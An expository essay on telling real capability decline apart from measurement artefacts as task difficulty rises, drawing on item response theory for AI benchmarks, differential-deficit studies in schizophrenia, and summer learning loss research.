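# Separating metric unreliability from real capability decline across task difficulty

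## What a falling score can mean

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits with tests. Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from right and wrong answers. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) do the same. They run a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and treat the share of correct answers as evidence of what the system can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes the parallel explicit. Psychologists built statistical models to separate true ability from test difficulty, and AI evaluation now needs something similar.

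Scores usually fall as items (individual scored questions or tasks) get harder and as reasoning depth, the number of dependent steps needed to solve an item, grows. Suppose a language model answers 73% of the easy items in a benchmark correctly and 12% of the hard ones. The score may have dropped because the model reasons worse once a problem passes a certain size, or because the hard items are harder even though the model reasons as well as before. The model may also have solved many of the hard items without getting credit, because a length limit cut off the long answers or the answer key was wrong.

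### Success at constant ability

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the ability of the test taker and the properties of the item. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, an IRT analysis of eleven language-model benchmarks, start from the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

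P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is ability and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and P depends only on the gap between them. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

If a language model's ability is fixed at θ = 1, its chance of success on an item of difficulty b is 1/(1 + exp(b − 1)). That chance is 73% at b = 0, 50% at b = 1, 27% at b = 2, and 12% at b = 3. These are the scores from the opening example, and they fall even though θ stays at 1.

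The overall score on a benchmark therefore depends on how its items are spread over difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole analysis on this point. If half the items have b = 0 and half have b = 1, the model with θ = 1 scores 62%. If half have b = 2 and half have b = 3, the same model scores 19%. Someone comparing only the headline scores could easily mistake this gap for a difference in skill.

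The two-parameter model extends the formula by multiplying θ − b by a discrimination a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability. The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate c, the chance that a very weak test taker answers correctly, so that P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). On multiple-choice items, c sets a floor on the expected score.

Nobody can tell an item's difficulty, b, just by reading it. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using the answers of 22 language models. NIST's *New Report* compares the estimated difficulties with the labels the question writers assigned, and the match is weak. The questions labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students and expert-level all have nearly the same median estimated difficulty. NIST suggests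 that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. In either case, a graph of scores against the writers' labels does not show how scores change with b.

Statisticians instead estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered what. Sun and colleagues point out that an item's failure rate is a poorer guide to its difficulty, because it depends on how capable the failing models were. For most of their 25 benchmarks they used twelve language models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts per item, and the difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, because the precision of a difficulty estimate depends mainly on the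 number of test takers, and tens or even hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than a large human sample. Repeated attempts measure each model's success rate on an item more precisely, but they don't increase the number of test takers. The estimates are probably weakest for the hardest items, which only the few strongest models solve.

### Ordinary difficulty effect, excess decline and measurement artefact

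The fall from 73% to 12% in the example is an ordinary difficulty effect, the fall in success expected on harder items when ability stays the same. An excess decline is a real fall in success beyond the expected one. A measurement artefact is a fall in the score caused by the test, its scoring or its sample, with no matching fall in what the model can do.

Suppose the model with θ = 1 scores 8% on the items with b = 3, where the formula gives 12%. This could be an excess decline, with the model performing on these items like one with θ = 0.6, perhaps because long problems require an ability that short ones don't. The score would also be about 8% if the model still solved 12% of the items but a length limit cut off 30% of those solutions before the final line. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator has to look at the answers or rerun the test with a higher limit, because the averages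 are the same in both.

The score falls 65 points, from 73% to 8%. The ordinary difficulty effect accounts for 61 of those points, so only the other four are in dispute. An evaluator who skips the calculation will look for some other cause of the whole drop.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of b. If a defect in an item affects every model in the calibration sample, the fitting procedure counts the defect as difficulty. For example, when a question has a wrong answer key, weak and strong models alike rarely match the key, so b comes out high and the failures look like an ordinary difficulty effect. The discrimination parameter gives some protection, because it is low for items on which stronger models do little better than weaker ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models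 and found that many low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

The estimate of b can absorb a real weakness in the same way. If every language model in the sample does poorly on twenty-step problems, those problems get a high b and no model shows an excess decline on them. Excess decline is therefore always relative to the test takers whose answers set the difficulties. To show that language models as a class decline too fast, one needs difficulties from another source, such as human test takers or a calculation of how success should fall with each added step.

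### Why noise alone does not lower an average

Noise by itself does not drag down average scores on hard items, although people often discuss falling scores as if it did. Classical test theory shows why. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write the theory as X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average that the test taker would reach over endless repetitions of the measurement, so the errors must average zero over those repetitions. Unreliability is this random error, which makes scores vary from one repetition to the next. It widens the interval around an average without shifting the average.

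Bias is error that pushes scores in one direction and does not average out. It is hard to detect in real data because nobody knows the students' true abilities. Smarter Balanced, an organisation that supplies tests to schools in several US states, therefore uses simulation. Its analysts invent students with known abilities, generate their answers and check how well the scoring recovers those abilities. Bias at one end of a scale may have little effect on the overall average. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* reports that average bias was close to zero for the 2023–24 tests, and that the small remainder came from underestimating students far below the lowest cut score. The scoring was nearly exact around the cut scores.

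Random error can mislead when there are few hard items. If the model with θ = 1 attempts ten items with b = 3, it should get about one right. In 28% of trials it will get none, and an evaluator who sees scores of 73%, 50%, 27% and then 0% as difficulty rises may well report a collapse. In 11% of trials it will get three or more, and the evaluator may report that performance has levelled off. The average over all trials is still 12%. With a thousand items, the standard error falls from about ten percentage points to about one, which makes both mistakes very unlikely.

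Rerunning the same ten items is a weaker remedy. It measures the model's accuracy on those items, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy, the model's accuracy on the wider population of similar items, has a wider uncertainty interval. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Sun and colleagues rescale the item difficulties in each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 and find the widest gap between neighbouring items. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty no wider than that gap, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. The same reasoning applies to a decline, with before and after swapped. The 2024 problem set from AIME, a US mathematics competition, has 30 problems. Its widest gap takes up 18% of the difficulty range, and its five widest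 gaps together take up half. Having more problems helps only partly, since HumanEval has 164 programming problems and still has a gap of more than 16%.

Error that consistently pushes scores down, and does so more on harder items, lowers the average. The table gives the expected scores of the model with θ = 1 under several kinds of test error. The length limit is the one from the example above, now with smaller losses on easier items.

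| Difficulty b | No test error | Guessing among four options | Grader reverses 10% of verdicts at random | Length limit cuts off 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 80% | 68% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 27% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% | 20% | 8% |

The careless grader makes the decline shallower. Most answers to the hard items are wrong, so random grading mistakes mark more wrong answers right than right answers wrong, which raises the score. These mistakes are random, but their effect is not pure random error in the strict classical sense, because they move the expected score on each item towards 50%. Guessing also makes the decline shallower, reducing the fall from 61 points to 46, so an artefact can mask a decline as well as mimic one. Only the length limit makes the fall steeper. To blame the test for a steep fall, an evaluator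 has to identify an error that steepens it and show that this error affects hard items more often, rather than just say that the benchmark is noisy.

### What one reliability figure averages away

Testers usually summarize random error with a single reliability coefficient, which is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. A coefficient of 1 means that all the differences between test takers' scores are real, and 0 means that they are all noise. Lee and Harris add that no one definition of repeating a test is correct in every case. It can mean using new items, new graders or a new day, and a coefficient that leaves out one of these will usually be too high.

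A test can have a high reliability coefficient and still be biased. According to Lee and Harris, bias lowers a test's validity but not its reliability. If the bias differs between test takers, its variance counts as true variance in the formula, which raises the coefficient. A length limit that always cuts off answers from the same verbose models would therefore make a benchmark look more dependable.

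The coefficient also depends on who takes the test. For high-school mathematics in 2023–24, Smarter Balanced reports a reliability of 0.929, based on an error variance of 949 and a score variance of 13,412. For the English learners among those students, the reliability is 0.745. Part of the drop reflects a narrower spread of scores rather than less precise measurement. English learners' scores have a variance of 6,090, which would lower the coefficient to 0.84 even if the error variance were unchanged. The rest of the drop comes from a higher error variance of 1,553, because English learners score lower on average and the test measures low scores less precisely. In the report's worked examples, a student with a score of 2751 has a standard error of 23 points, while a student with a score of 2375 has a standard error of 66.

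A single reliability figure cannot show how precision differs across ability levels. In Smarter Balanced's chapter on its 2025–26 interim tests, the error term in the reliability formula is the average of the squared standard errors across ability levels, weighted by the number of students at each level. Very poor precision at a level with few students can therefore have little effect on the result.

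These school tests are imprecise for weaker students, but AI benchmarks can be imprecise for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues found that the difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while the top models in their sample, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. On the one-parameter curve, a model with θ = 3 answers an item with b = 1 correctly 88% of the time and a model with θ = 4 does so 95% of the time, so even the hardest items barely separate the two. A reliability coefficient for the whole group could still look excellent, because the sample also contained much weaker models and a wide spread of ability makes the true variance large. It would be the wrong number for an evaluator who wants to know what happens when a strong model reaches its limit, since the benchmark has almost no items near that limit.

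### Three tools

**How precise is the estimate at this level?** The conditional standard error is the uncertainty of an ability estimate at one ability level, not averaged over all levels. It is small where the test has many items with difficulty close to that level. Hofmann and colleagues use the same principle to choose benchmark items for each language model, since an item adds most to the estimate's precision when its difficulty equals the model's ability.

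**Do the items measure the same thing in every group or condition?** Measurement invariance means that test takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores in every group or condition compared. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for DIF between language versions of a benchmark. The study uses the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages as anchors to put the versions on one scale, then tests every other item for a shift in difficulty. This method would miss a shift that affected the anchors as much as the other items.

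**Where does the error come from?** Classical test theory combines all measurement error into one term. A generalizability study (G study) divides the variance in scores among sources such as items, graders and runs, and a decision study (D study) then estimates how precise the score would be with more or fewer of each. NIST makes a similar division with a related statistical method. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and their success varied more from question to question. On the formal fallacies task, the pattern was reversed. An evaluator with money for more testing should spend more of it on new questions for the table task and on repeated runs for the fallacies task.

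## Harder tests and the schizophrenia deficit

Clinical psychologists met this problem while studying how schizophrenia impairs thinking. Patients do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so a low score on one task is weak evidence about the illness. Researchers looked instead for a differential deficit, a larger shortfall on some tasks than on others. When patients trailed healthy controls slightly on an easy task and badly on a harder one, researchers tended to infer that the illness had damaged a specific ability the harder task required.

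Distraction was one candidate explanation for the deficit. *Distractibility in Schizophrenia and Organic Cerebral Disease*, a 1967 paper, describes a theory that a mental filter normally keeps irrelevant stimuli out of consciousness and that this filter fails in schizophrenia. An experimenter can test the theory by reading out digits for people to repeat, with and without irrelevant digits in between. If the irrelevant digits lower patients' scores more than controls' scores, the filter appears faulty. But the irrelevant digits also make the task harder for everybody, and that alone may explain the patients' larger drop.

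The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman had studied disordered thought for almost ten years when they began to suspect that much of the field's evidence was of this kind. They recall in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984) that the suspicion arose in a seminar with graduate students and extended to their own findings. A general deficit, meaning poorer performance on all kinds of tasks, is easy to mistake for a specific one because patients fall furthest behind on the tasks with the highest reliability and variance. In a 1973 article, the Chapmans judged that artefacts obscured the findings in most of the several dozen studies of differential deficit that appeared each year.

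### One gap in ability, many gaps in score

A test's discriminating power is how well it turns true differences between people into differences in score. This power varies from test to test, and when it does, even a uniform deficit will look uneven across the tests.

Suppose that controls have an ability of θ = 1 and patients θ = 0 on every kind of task, so there is no specific deficit at all. The groups are one logit, or one unit of the ability scale, apart. The one-parameter IRT model then gives these expected scores:

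| Item difficulty b | Controls (θ = 1) | Patients (θ = 0) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| −1 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 points |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The gap between the groups grows from 3 points on items at b = −3 to 24 points on items at b = 0.5 because nearly everyone gets the easy items right, so scores on them reflect little of the difference in ability. Each group shows only the ordinary effect of difficulty, but a researcher who compares these two sets of items may report that patients have special trouble with the harder task. If the researcher compared b = 0.5 with b = 4 instead, the gap would shrink, and patients would seem to cope unusually well with very hard problems.

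The choice of scale also affects how the deficit appears to change with difficulty. Patients make 2.6 times as many errors as controls at b = −3 but only 1.6 times as many at b = 0.5, which could be taken as evidence of special trouble with *easy* items. In log-odds, the gap is one logit at every difficulty.

Chapman and Chapman base the argument on classical test theory, where a test's true-score variance equals its reliability multiplied by its observed variance. If two tests both have an observed standard deviation of 10 points, but reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their true-score standard deviations are 9.5 and 6.3 points. Patients who average one true-score standard deviation below controls on both tests would then trail by 9.5 points on the more reliable test and 6.3 on the other. This is consistent with the rule that random error doesn't change an average. Ability accounts for less of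 the spread in scores on the less reliable test, so the same shortfall in ability lowers the score less.

Items of medium difficulty tend to spread people's scores out most. The variance of a right-or-wrong item is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who get it right. This variance is 0.25 when half of them do and about 0.05 when 95% do.

### Matching the tasks

The 1973 article's remedy is to compare tasks that discriminate equally well. The tester matches them on reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the item difficulty distribution. One way is to write more items than either task needs, try them out on healthy people and keep two sets that match on these measures. Patients then take both sets. A general deficit should produce about the same gap between patients and healthy people on each set, so a larger gap on one is evidence of a specific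 deficit.

Chapman and Chapman insist on using only healthy people for the matching. Suppose distractors make every item one logit harder for patients, beyond their effect on controls. A tester who included patients in the matching sample would find the distractor items too hard and replace them with easier ones, which would remove part of the effect under study.

A digit-span study published in 1975 applied the method to distraction. The researchers built two pairs of tests, one with shorter strings of digits than the other. Each pair had a neutral test and a distractor test, which placed irrelevant digits between the relevant ones. They recruited 150 people without schizophrenia: 50 inmates of a correctional institution, 50 attendants at a state hospital and 50 undergraduates. Using data from 100 of them, the researchers matched the tests in each pair on the mean and variance of difficulty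 and on coefficient alpha, a measure of reliability based on how consistently the items rank people. They then checked the match on the other 50, because some of the similarity found in one sample may be due to chance.

Nineteen patients with chronic schizophrenia then took the tests and showed a differential deficit on the longer distractor test but not on the shorter one. The researchers suggested that distraction interferes with how patients organise material in short-term memory. If the patients had simply failed to filter out distractors, they would presumably have had trouble with the short strings as well.

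The positive result is more convincing than the absence of a deficit on the short strings. Matching keeps the comparison between a distractor test and its neutral partner fair, but it doesn't make the short pair as sensitive as the long pair, and a sample of 19 could easily miss a modest deficit on the short strings. Matching can also show that distractors lower patients' scores more than an equally hard task without distractors does, but not whether patients decline too fast as strings get longer, because a short test that matches a long one in difficulty is no longer the easier test.

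### Objections to matching

A tester can make a neutral test as hard as a distractor test by, for example, using longer strings, but the neutral test then strains memory span more than the distractor test does, so the two differ in more than distraction. Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, argue that matching inevitably confounds the mental processes under study and leaves the results theoretically ambiguous. They also dispute a premise of the method, citing evidence that changes in reliability can either increase or decrease the separation between groups. Reliability reflects every consistent difference between people, including differences unrelated to the illness, so a test can become more reliable without separating patients from controls any better.

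Knight and Silverstein would instead have the researcher name the mental process thought to be damaged, then look for a pattern of results that a general deficit would not produce. For example, if patients fail to group the parts of an image into wholes, they should do *better* than controls on a task where grouping misleads people. Poor attention or low motivation would be unlikely to give them that advantage.

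A related method in vision research varies difficulty rather than holding it constant. *Windows to the soul*, a review of vision science as a tool for studying schizophrenia, recommends the psychometric function, a curve that relates performance to a physical property of the stimulus, such as its contrast. The curve yields a threshold, which is the contrast a person needs to reach a set accuracy. Its slope indicates how reliable that threshold is, since inconsistent performance flattens the curve. If patients need more contrast than controls but their curve is just as steep, inconsistent responding is a poor explanation for the difference.

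Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, defends matching in the same issue of the journal. Deficits often occur together, so showing that one is specific requires a control task, and the comparison is ambiguous if one task is more sensitive than the other. Strauss thinks that testers can match tasks while checking that this doesn't distort what they measure, and that matching is often still necessary. The two positions are closer than they look, because although a prediction that patients will outperform controls needs no matching, many theories of schizophrenia make no such prediction. A researcher who can only predict a *larger* deficit still has to deal with discriminating power.

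Even when matching works, two other problems can remain, which Baron and Treiman (1980) describe in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*. One group may be less familiar with the task or its materials, or the groups may differ in an ability broader or narrower than the one the researcher has in mind. They find all three problems in research on child development, learning disabilities and intelligence as well as on mental illness.

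Matching two tasks on difficulty does not ensure that they will reveal a deficit equally well, because items of equal difficulty can differ in discriminating power. If two items both have b = 0.5, but one has a discrimination parameter of 2 and the other 0.5, the patients and controls in the table would differ by 46 points on the first and 12 on the second. Guessing also narrows the gap. If an item with b = 0.5 and ordinary discrimination offers two options, and people who don't know the answer guess, the gap halves from 24 points to 12.

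In 1978 the Chapmans suggested using true-score variance to measure a test's discriminating power. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, a study of first-episode schizophrenia, uses this measure to compare two tests. In the AX-CPT, people give one response when the letter X follows A and a different response to all other pairs. On the critical "BX" trials, X follows some other letter, so anyone who has lost track of the first letter is likely to get them wrong. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word, and on the hard trials the word names a different colour. Patients had a specific deficit on the AX-CPT, while their Stroop performance was relatively intact. True-score variance was 2.74 on the BX trials and 15.76 on the hard Stroop trials, so a general deficit should have shown up more strongly on the Stroop test. The hard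 Stroop trials also had less true-score variance than the easy ones (22.81).

This argument is reasonable if true-score variance tracks discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) casts doubt on that with a simulation. Two groups with known, replicable ability scores took simulated free-response and forced-choice tests that varied in difficulty, reliability, observed variance and number of items. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in the replicable ability scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3, and its performance varied with the properties of the test. The AX-CPT result may still be right, but the variance figures support it less than they seemed to. The simulation doesn't affect the original warning about general deficits, but it does mean that a researcher can't dismiss the warning by reporting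 that two tests have similar true-score variance.

### When the controls are the badly measured group

Studies using item response theory suggest that healthy people are harder to measure than patients, although researchers might expect the opposite because illness may make patients' responses erratic. Thomas, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *An application of item response theory to fMRI data*, examined a task in which people memorise eight line drawings and then pick the familiar drawing from each of several pairs. The average item was about one standard deviation too easy for the healthy controls. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the task could distinguish between people with impaired memory but not between most controls.

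The evidence was thin, partly because the study had 18 volunteers and no patients, whereas models of this kind normally need data from hundreds or thousands of people. To get stable estimates, the researchers gave the model strong starting assumptions, including an average difficulty of minus one standard deviation, and their estimate came out close to that value. Of the three versions with looser assumptions, one produced no estimates and another estimated a guessing rate of 84% on a task with two options.

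The AX-CPT shows a similar imbalance in data that include patients. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* discusses a data set in which AX-CPT scores correlated more strongly with a memory test among patients than among controls. The AX-CPT was also less reliable among the controls, significantly so on two of its four trial types. Because low reliability weakens correlations, the difference between the groups could come entirely from the test rather than from a different link between the two abilities in schizophrenia.

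The most direct evidence comes from the N-back task, a popular working memory test in which people see a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item n places earlier. The load rises with n. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia*, published in 2017, tested 42 undergraduates, 25 community controls, 33 outpatients with schizophrenia and 17 inpatients. The researchers varied the load, the number of syllables in the words and the presentation time, then estimated difficulty and precision with a model that combined IRT and signal detection theory. Load and item type were the strongest predictors of difficulty. The task measured patients more precisely than controls because its difficulty suited the patients' abilities, while most conditions were too easy for everyone else. For example, on twenty easy items, two people whose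 abilities are three and four logits above the items' difficulty should score 19.1 and 19.6, so a single lapse of attention could reverse their order.

The researchers also simulated N-back tasks made up mainly of 1-back and 2-back conditions. These tasks were unreliable and reduced Cohen's d, the difference between group averages in standard deviations, by as much as 50%. In classical test theory, a 50% reduction corresponds to a reliability of 0.25. A true difference of one standard deviation would then appear as half a standard deviation, and a study would need about four times as many participants to detect it.

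The 50% figure is the worst case in a simulation, and the human samples were small. Still, the result makes it risky to infer much from a gap that widens with memory load. A constant difference in ability would produce a small gap at 1-back, where controls are nearly perfect, and a larger one at higher loads, where they make more mistakes. Harder items would measure the controls better. As Thomas and colleagues note, IRT lets researchers give different groups different items and still place everyone on one scale, though this works only if the items that connect the groups function the same way in both.

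## Summer learning loss and the change of test form

Education researchers ran into a similar problem when they studied summer learning loss. American schools close for about eleven weeks each summer, and researchers have long asked whether pupils forget what they learned and whether poorer pupils forget more. To find out, they test the same children in spring and again in autumn. Until about 2000, nearly all of these studies switched to a harder test in autumn, so the test changed over the same period in which the children's knowledge might have changed.

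The best-known of these studies is the Beginning School Study, which followed 838 children in 20 Baltimore public schools from first grade in 1982 to the end of eighth grade in 1990. According to von Hippel (2019), first graders in high-poverty schools, where at least 40% of pupils received subsidised meals, scored 16 points below other first graders in reading. By the end of eighth grade the gap was 56 points, and all of its growth seemed to happen in the summers. Alexander, Entwisle and Olson, who worked on the study, interpreted this in *Lasting Consequences of the Summer Learning Gap* to mean that family and community influences widen the gap while school offsets them.

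Average reading scores in Baltimore didn't fall over the summer, going from 339 in the spring of first grade to 340 the next autumn. The supposed loss was relative, with poorer children slipping further behind. *Do Test Score Gaps Grow Before, During, or Between the School Years* (von Hippel and Hamrock, 2019) describes two measurement artefacts, one from the score scale and one from the change of test form, that could produce this pattern even if the children's abilities stayed the same distance apart.

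### A scale that spreads with age

The Baltimore researchers used a version of the California Achievement Test whose publisher converted answers into scores by Thurstone scaling, a method from 1925. As von Hippel and Hamrock describe it, the method treats every item as perfectly discriminating, meaning that pupils always succeed on items below their ability and always fail on items above it. Real items discriminate less sharply, and if the items for older children discriminate better, the children's scores will spread apart as they get older.

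Two pupils who are one logit apart, like the patients and controls in the last section, might succeed 38% and 62% of the time on items with b = 0.5 and a discrimination of 1. If the next year's items have the same difficulty but a discrimination of 2, the same pupils succeed 27% and 73% of the time. A model that estimates discrimination still puts them one logit apart, but a model that fixes it at 1 puts them two logits apart.

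This may be what happened to the California test. On the Thurstone scale, the standard deviation of scores at least doubled between first and eighth grade. In 1985 the publisher introduced new forms with IRT scaling, and their standard deviation shrank over the same grades. Nobody established why, and because the items and the scaling method changed together, comparing the old and new forms can't separate their effects.

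The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, a federal survey of children who started kindergarten in 1998, provides a cleaner example. From the same children's answers, it produced both an IRT ability estimate and an estimate of how many items each child would have got right out of the whole item pool. Between first and eighth grade, the reading gap between poor and non-poor children grew by 224% on the number-right score and shrank by 26% on the ability score. The pool had many items of medium difficulty and few easy ones, so children's number-right scores rose fastest when they reached the middle of the range. Non-poor children got there first and appeared to pull away. Similarly, the gap between patients and controls in the schizophrenia example was widest on items of medium difficulty.

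### A new form every autumn

Baltimore pupils answered the same questions in the autumn and spring of each grade, then took a harder test form the following autumn. The researchers therefore measured school-year learning on one set of questions and summer learning across two different sets.

A pupil whose ability stays at θ = 1 gets 73% right on a spring form with items at b = 0 but 50% on an autumn form with items at b = 1, an apparent loss of 23 percentage points.

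Test publishers adjust the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment has to be accurate. Suppose the publisher thinks the new form is 0.8 logits harder when it is really 1 logit harder. A pupil whose ability is still 1 logit gets half the items right but receives an estimate of 0.8, and so seems to have lost 0.2 logits over the summer. If the pupil then gains 0.5 logits by spring, the estimate rises to 1.3. The school-year gain is correct because the same error affects both scores, so the error appears only as summer loss.

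This error lowers everyone's score equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between groups. A gap widens only if the forms also differ in discrimination. The table shows two groups that stay exactly one logit apart in ability. Each form discriminates 20% better than the last, but the scoring model doesn't account for the improvement.

| Test | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1, autumn (form 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
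| Grade 1, spring (form 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grade 2, autumn (form 2) | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Grade 2, spring (form 2) | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Grade 3, autumn (form 3) | 1.00 | 1.44 |

The measured gap grows every summer but not during the school year. After seven changes of form, it would be 3.6 times its original size, close to the 3.5-fold rise from 16 points to 56.

The real scores fit this explanation only in part. In the Baltimore data, researchers can separate summer from school-year growth for five summers. The standard deviation of reading scores rose in the first three (46 to 53, 52 to 58 and 61 to 67) but fell slightly in the other two. Von Hippel and Hamrock rescaled the scores so that the standard deviation of ability was the same at every age. This cut the growth in the gap between high-poverty and low-poverty schools from 244% to 13%, which was within the margin of error. But the rescaled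 gap still widened by about 0.15 standard deviations each summer and narrowed by about 0.13 each school year.

So the tripling was mostly an artefact of the scale, while the summer widening could still be real. Rescaling removes a stretch that affects all pupils alike, but not the effect of a new test form that is harder specifically for children in poor schools. Such a form would produce the same zigzag as a real summer setback that pupils then recover from at school.

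### Anchor items and vertical scaling

Vertical scaling is the standard way to compare scores from tests of different difficulty. It places the tests for several grades on one scale using anchor items, which appear on the tests of neighbouring grades. Briggs illustrates it in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* with simulated pupils in grades 3 to 6. Each grade has 1,000 pupils and a 20-item test that shares ten items with the test for the next grade.

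The analyst first fits the one-parameter model to each grade separately, setting each grade's average ability to zero. This puts the grades on different scales, and an anchor item looks easier in the higher grade because the pupils there are more able. An item might have b = 0.5 among third graders and b = −0.3 among fourth graders. If the item works the same way in both grades, the fourth graders must be 0.8 logits ahead. The analyst averages this difference over the ten anchors to link the two grades, does the same for each neighbouring pair and adds up the links. Briggs built in true gains of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 logits, and the method recovered 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. An error in the lowest link would have shifted every grade above it.

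The simulation worked well partly because the answers followed the model and the anchors kept the same difficulty in every grade. Real data need a separate check that anchor difficulty stays the same across grades, using the invariance tests covered later under MMLU.

Even with good anchors, the analyst still has to choose a scale. An IRT ability score is linear in the log-odds of success, but von Hippel and Hamrock point out that a scale linear in the odds would fit the answers equally well. If two pupils start at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and each gain two logits, the gap between them stays at 1 in log-odds but grows from 1.7 to 12.7 in odds.

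Measuring summer loss is simpler than measuring growth across several grades because it requires only one link, between the spring and autumn tests. That link is necessary because when a test gets harder just as the condition under study changes, either change can lower scores, and only items common to both occasions can separate the two effects.

### What modern tests changed

Many newer tests are adaptive, giving harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. The questions for all pupils come from one pool with known difficulties, so the test form doesn't change abruptly in autumn. On two such tests with IRT ability scores, von Hippel and Hamrock found that gaps between groups grew on average by only 3% in reading and 4% in maths from first to eighth grade. Most of the inequality was already present when the children started school.

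The averages hide some disagreement between the two sources. The reading gap between high-poverty and low-poverty schools shrank by 13% in the federal survey but grew by 31% on the MAP tests, which the testing organisation NWEA supplies to schools. In the federal data, which covered only one summer, the gap grew faster in summer than during the school year. On the MAP tests, it grew at about the same rate in both periods across all grades from kindergarten to eighth.

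In *Findings on Summer Learning Loss Often Fail to Replicate*, Workman, von Hippel and Merry (2023) compared three adaptive, IRT-scaled tests from the 2010s. They grouped children in the same way and fitted the same models for each test, but the estimates of average loss per summer, in standard deviations, differed widely between tests.

| Test | Reading loss | Maths loss |
|---|---|---|
| NWEA (kindergarten to grade 5) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
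| Renaissance (grades 1 to 5) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Federal survey, 2010 cohort (kindergarten to grade 2) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The NWEA reading figure equals nearly three months of school learning, and the federal figure equals less than a week. Only two findings held on all three tests: large gaps existed when children began school, and children learned quickly during the school year but made little or no progress in summer. Results were inconsistent across the three tests on whether gaps between rich and poor schools grow faster in summer.

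Workman and colleagues argue by elimination that measurement is the most likely reason the NWEA and federal results differ. Different samples are a poor explanation, because the NWEA losses looked large in nearly every district. Different grades don't explain it either, because the NWEA losses were largest in the summer after first grade, when the federal test showed none. That leaves differences in the IRT models, the adaptive procedures and the skills tested. Older research found that pupils forget arithmetic procedures faster than mathematical concepts, so a test with more calculation could correctly show a bigger loss. The researchers couldn't check this because the test items are confidential.

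Test dates deserve more scrutiny than they get in this debate. Children in the federal survey took the spring test about seven weeks before school ended and the autumn test about eight weeks after it resumed. To estimate the summer change, analysts have to subtract the learning from those fifteen or so weeks of school, assuming that pupils learn at a constant rate all year. At the survey's average rate in reading, they subtract roughly 0.45 standard deviations, which is fifteen times the loss that remains. The same calculation for the NWEA tests suggests that about two-thirds of the reading loss comes from the adjustment. Kuhfeld and Soland (2020), in *The learning curve*, examined scores from over seven million pupils and found that the assumption of constant learning is often unjustified, particularly in reading. The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of test. Brookings'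 *Is summer learning loss real, and does it widen test score gaps* cites an analysis of another modern test, i-Ready, in which one method gave a summer gain of 0.02 standard deviations and another a drop of 0.22.

### Evidence that some of the loss is real

The largest study, *School's Out* (Atteberry and McEachin, 2019), used 203 million MAP scores from nearly 18 million pupils, collected between 2008 and 2016. Depending on the grade, the average pupil lost 17–28% of the previous school year's gain in reading and language over the summer, and 25–34% in maths. In first grade, for example, pupils gained 23.7 points in reading and then lost 6.6 over the summer.

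Random error is negligible with 203 million scores, but bias may not be. The scores all come from one testing system, and the researchers had to estimate many of the school calendars they used to adjust for test dates.

Their evidence on individual pupils is harder to dismiss. More than twice as many pupils lost ground in five consecutive summers as would be expected if losses were independent from year to year, and these pupils lost nearly 40% of their school-year gains. Chance errors in one summer's tests shouldn't recur in the next summer's. Either these pupils forget more, or something else lowers their scores every autumn.

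Chance can more easily produce other patterns in the same kind of data. An article in the education magazine Kappan reports that pupils who gained more on the MAP tests during the school year also lost more over the summer. Both figures depend on the same spring score, so a pupil who scores three points too high in spring by luck will appear to gain three extra points during the year and then lose them over the summer.

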